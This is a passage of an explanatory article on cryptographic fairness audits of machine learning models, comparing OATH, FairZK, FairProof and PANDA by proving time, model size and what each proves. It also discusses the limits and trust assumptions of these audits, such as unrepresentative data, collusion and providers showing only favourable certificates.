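In the audit phase, the provider proves the two groups' rates among these customers without revealing individual records. It also proves that a sample of the decisions came from the committed model. The required sample size hardly depends on the number of customers. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH can replace a million proofs with 7,600. If 7,600 randomly chosen decisions all pass this check, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.04% of all the decisions came from another model.

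A provider can't pass an OATH audit by choosing a convenient dataset, because the audit uses the people the provider actually served. The drawback is that an unfair system may serve many people before the audit. Franzese and colleagues report an average audit time of 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters, but the total can still be large. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a full proof would take 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

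FairZK itself avoids running the network on anyone's record. It calculates a limit on the gap between the groups from the weights and two kinds of summary statistics: δᵢ, the difference between the groups' averages for attribute i, and Δᵢ, the furthest that anyone's value lies from their group's average. For a logistic regression with weights wᵢ, the limit is

gap ≤ 0.25 |Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ| + 0.5 Σᵢ |wᵢ|Δᵢ.

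For a deep network, FairZK applies a similar formula layer by layer, using the maximum amount each layer can stretch its input. Proving the limit took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, and the provider needs to repeat the proof only when the model or the set of statistics changes.

The formula is quick to compute but very imprecise. Suppose a logistic regression has a weight of 0.6 on interview score and −0.16 on experience, and is applied to women and men who have exactly the same mix of scores from 1 to 5 and experience from 0 to 5 years. The true gap is 0. The formula's first part is also 0 because the averages are equal, but its second part is 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2.5) = 0.8, so it limits the gap only to 0.8. If the model has no bias term, simple interval arithmetic gives a tighter limit of 0.5, because all the predicted probabilities lie between 45% and 95%. Zhang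 and colleagues found that their limit correlates closely with measured fairness, so it may help to rank models, but it would rarely be tight enough to certify one.

The formula also limits the gap between average predicted probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues treat as demographic parity. Once a threshold turns probabilities into decisions, the gap in hiring rates can differ widely from the gap in averages. Suppose every woman has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half the men have 0.9 and half have 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, but an employer using a threshold of 0.5 would hire all of the women and half of the men.

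The table compares the four systems.

| System | What it proves about fairness | Largest network tested | Proving time | Link to actual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision as one customer, if the missing check is added | 130 parameters | 1.2–4.9 minutes per customer | Proof with every decision |
| PANDA | Small changes to one record leave the decision unchanged, apart from rounding | 2.9 million | Up to 5.6 minutes per record | Follows from each certificate, apart from rounding |
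| OATH | Groups' favourable-decision rates differ by no more than a set limit among actual customers | 42.5 million | 9.7 seconds per query, on average | Proof for a random sample |
| FairZK | Groups' average probabilities differ by no more than a calculated limit | 47 million | 5.7 minutes per model | Needs a separate proof |

None of these audits proves dependency fairness over a whole input domain. For an employer's small hiring model, OATH gives the most useful evidence about group rates, while FairProof suits an applicant who wants assurance about one decision. R2esPIR is much easier to introduce than either, but passing it shows only that deceiving the auditor would have been risky for the provider.

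### What remains to be trusted

Cryptography does not establish that the data are right. OATH assumes that customers submit truthful records, that nobody invents customers, and that the provider, the auditor and the customers do not collude. FairZK's statistics can come from a census, but job applicants may differ greatly from the general population. The statistics can also come from a private dataset, whose owner can prove that the calculation was correct but not that the dataset represents the applicants. If an auditor supplies OATH's calibration data, the provider has to trust the auditor's choice of data instead.

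Someone also has to judge whether the proven property is worth having. A provider could correctly prove a FairZK limit of 0.8, or give a customer a FairProof certificate with a distance so small that it covers nobody else. Zhong and colleagues warn that companies could show only their favourable certificates, and that keeping weights secret rules out other kinds of inspection. A regulator can reduce the risk of weak or selectively disclosed proofs by setting the property and the acceptable limit in advance, and by choosing which customers' certificates to examine.

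A commitment identifies a set of weights but does not ensure that the provider uses them. That requires proofs that each decision came from the committed weights, and everyone has to check those proofs against the same published commitment. Otherwise, a provider could commit to one model for some customers and another for the rest. Yadav and colleagues leave the commitment's implementation to existing tools. Each new model version needs a new commitment and a new fairness proof.

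Proofs for individual decisions are still slow for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters.
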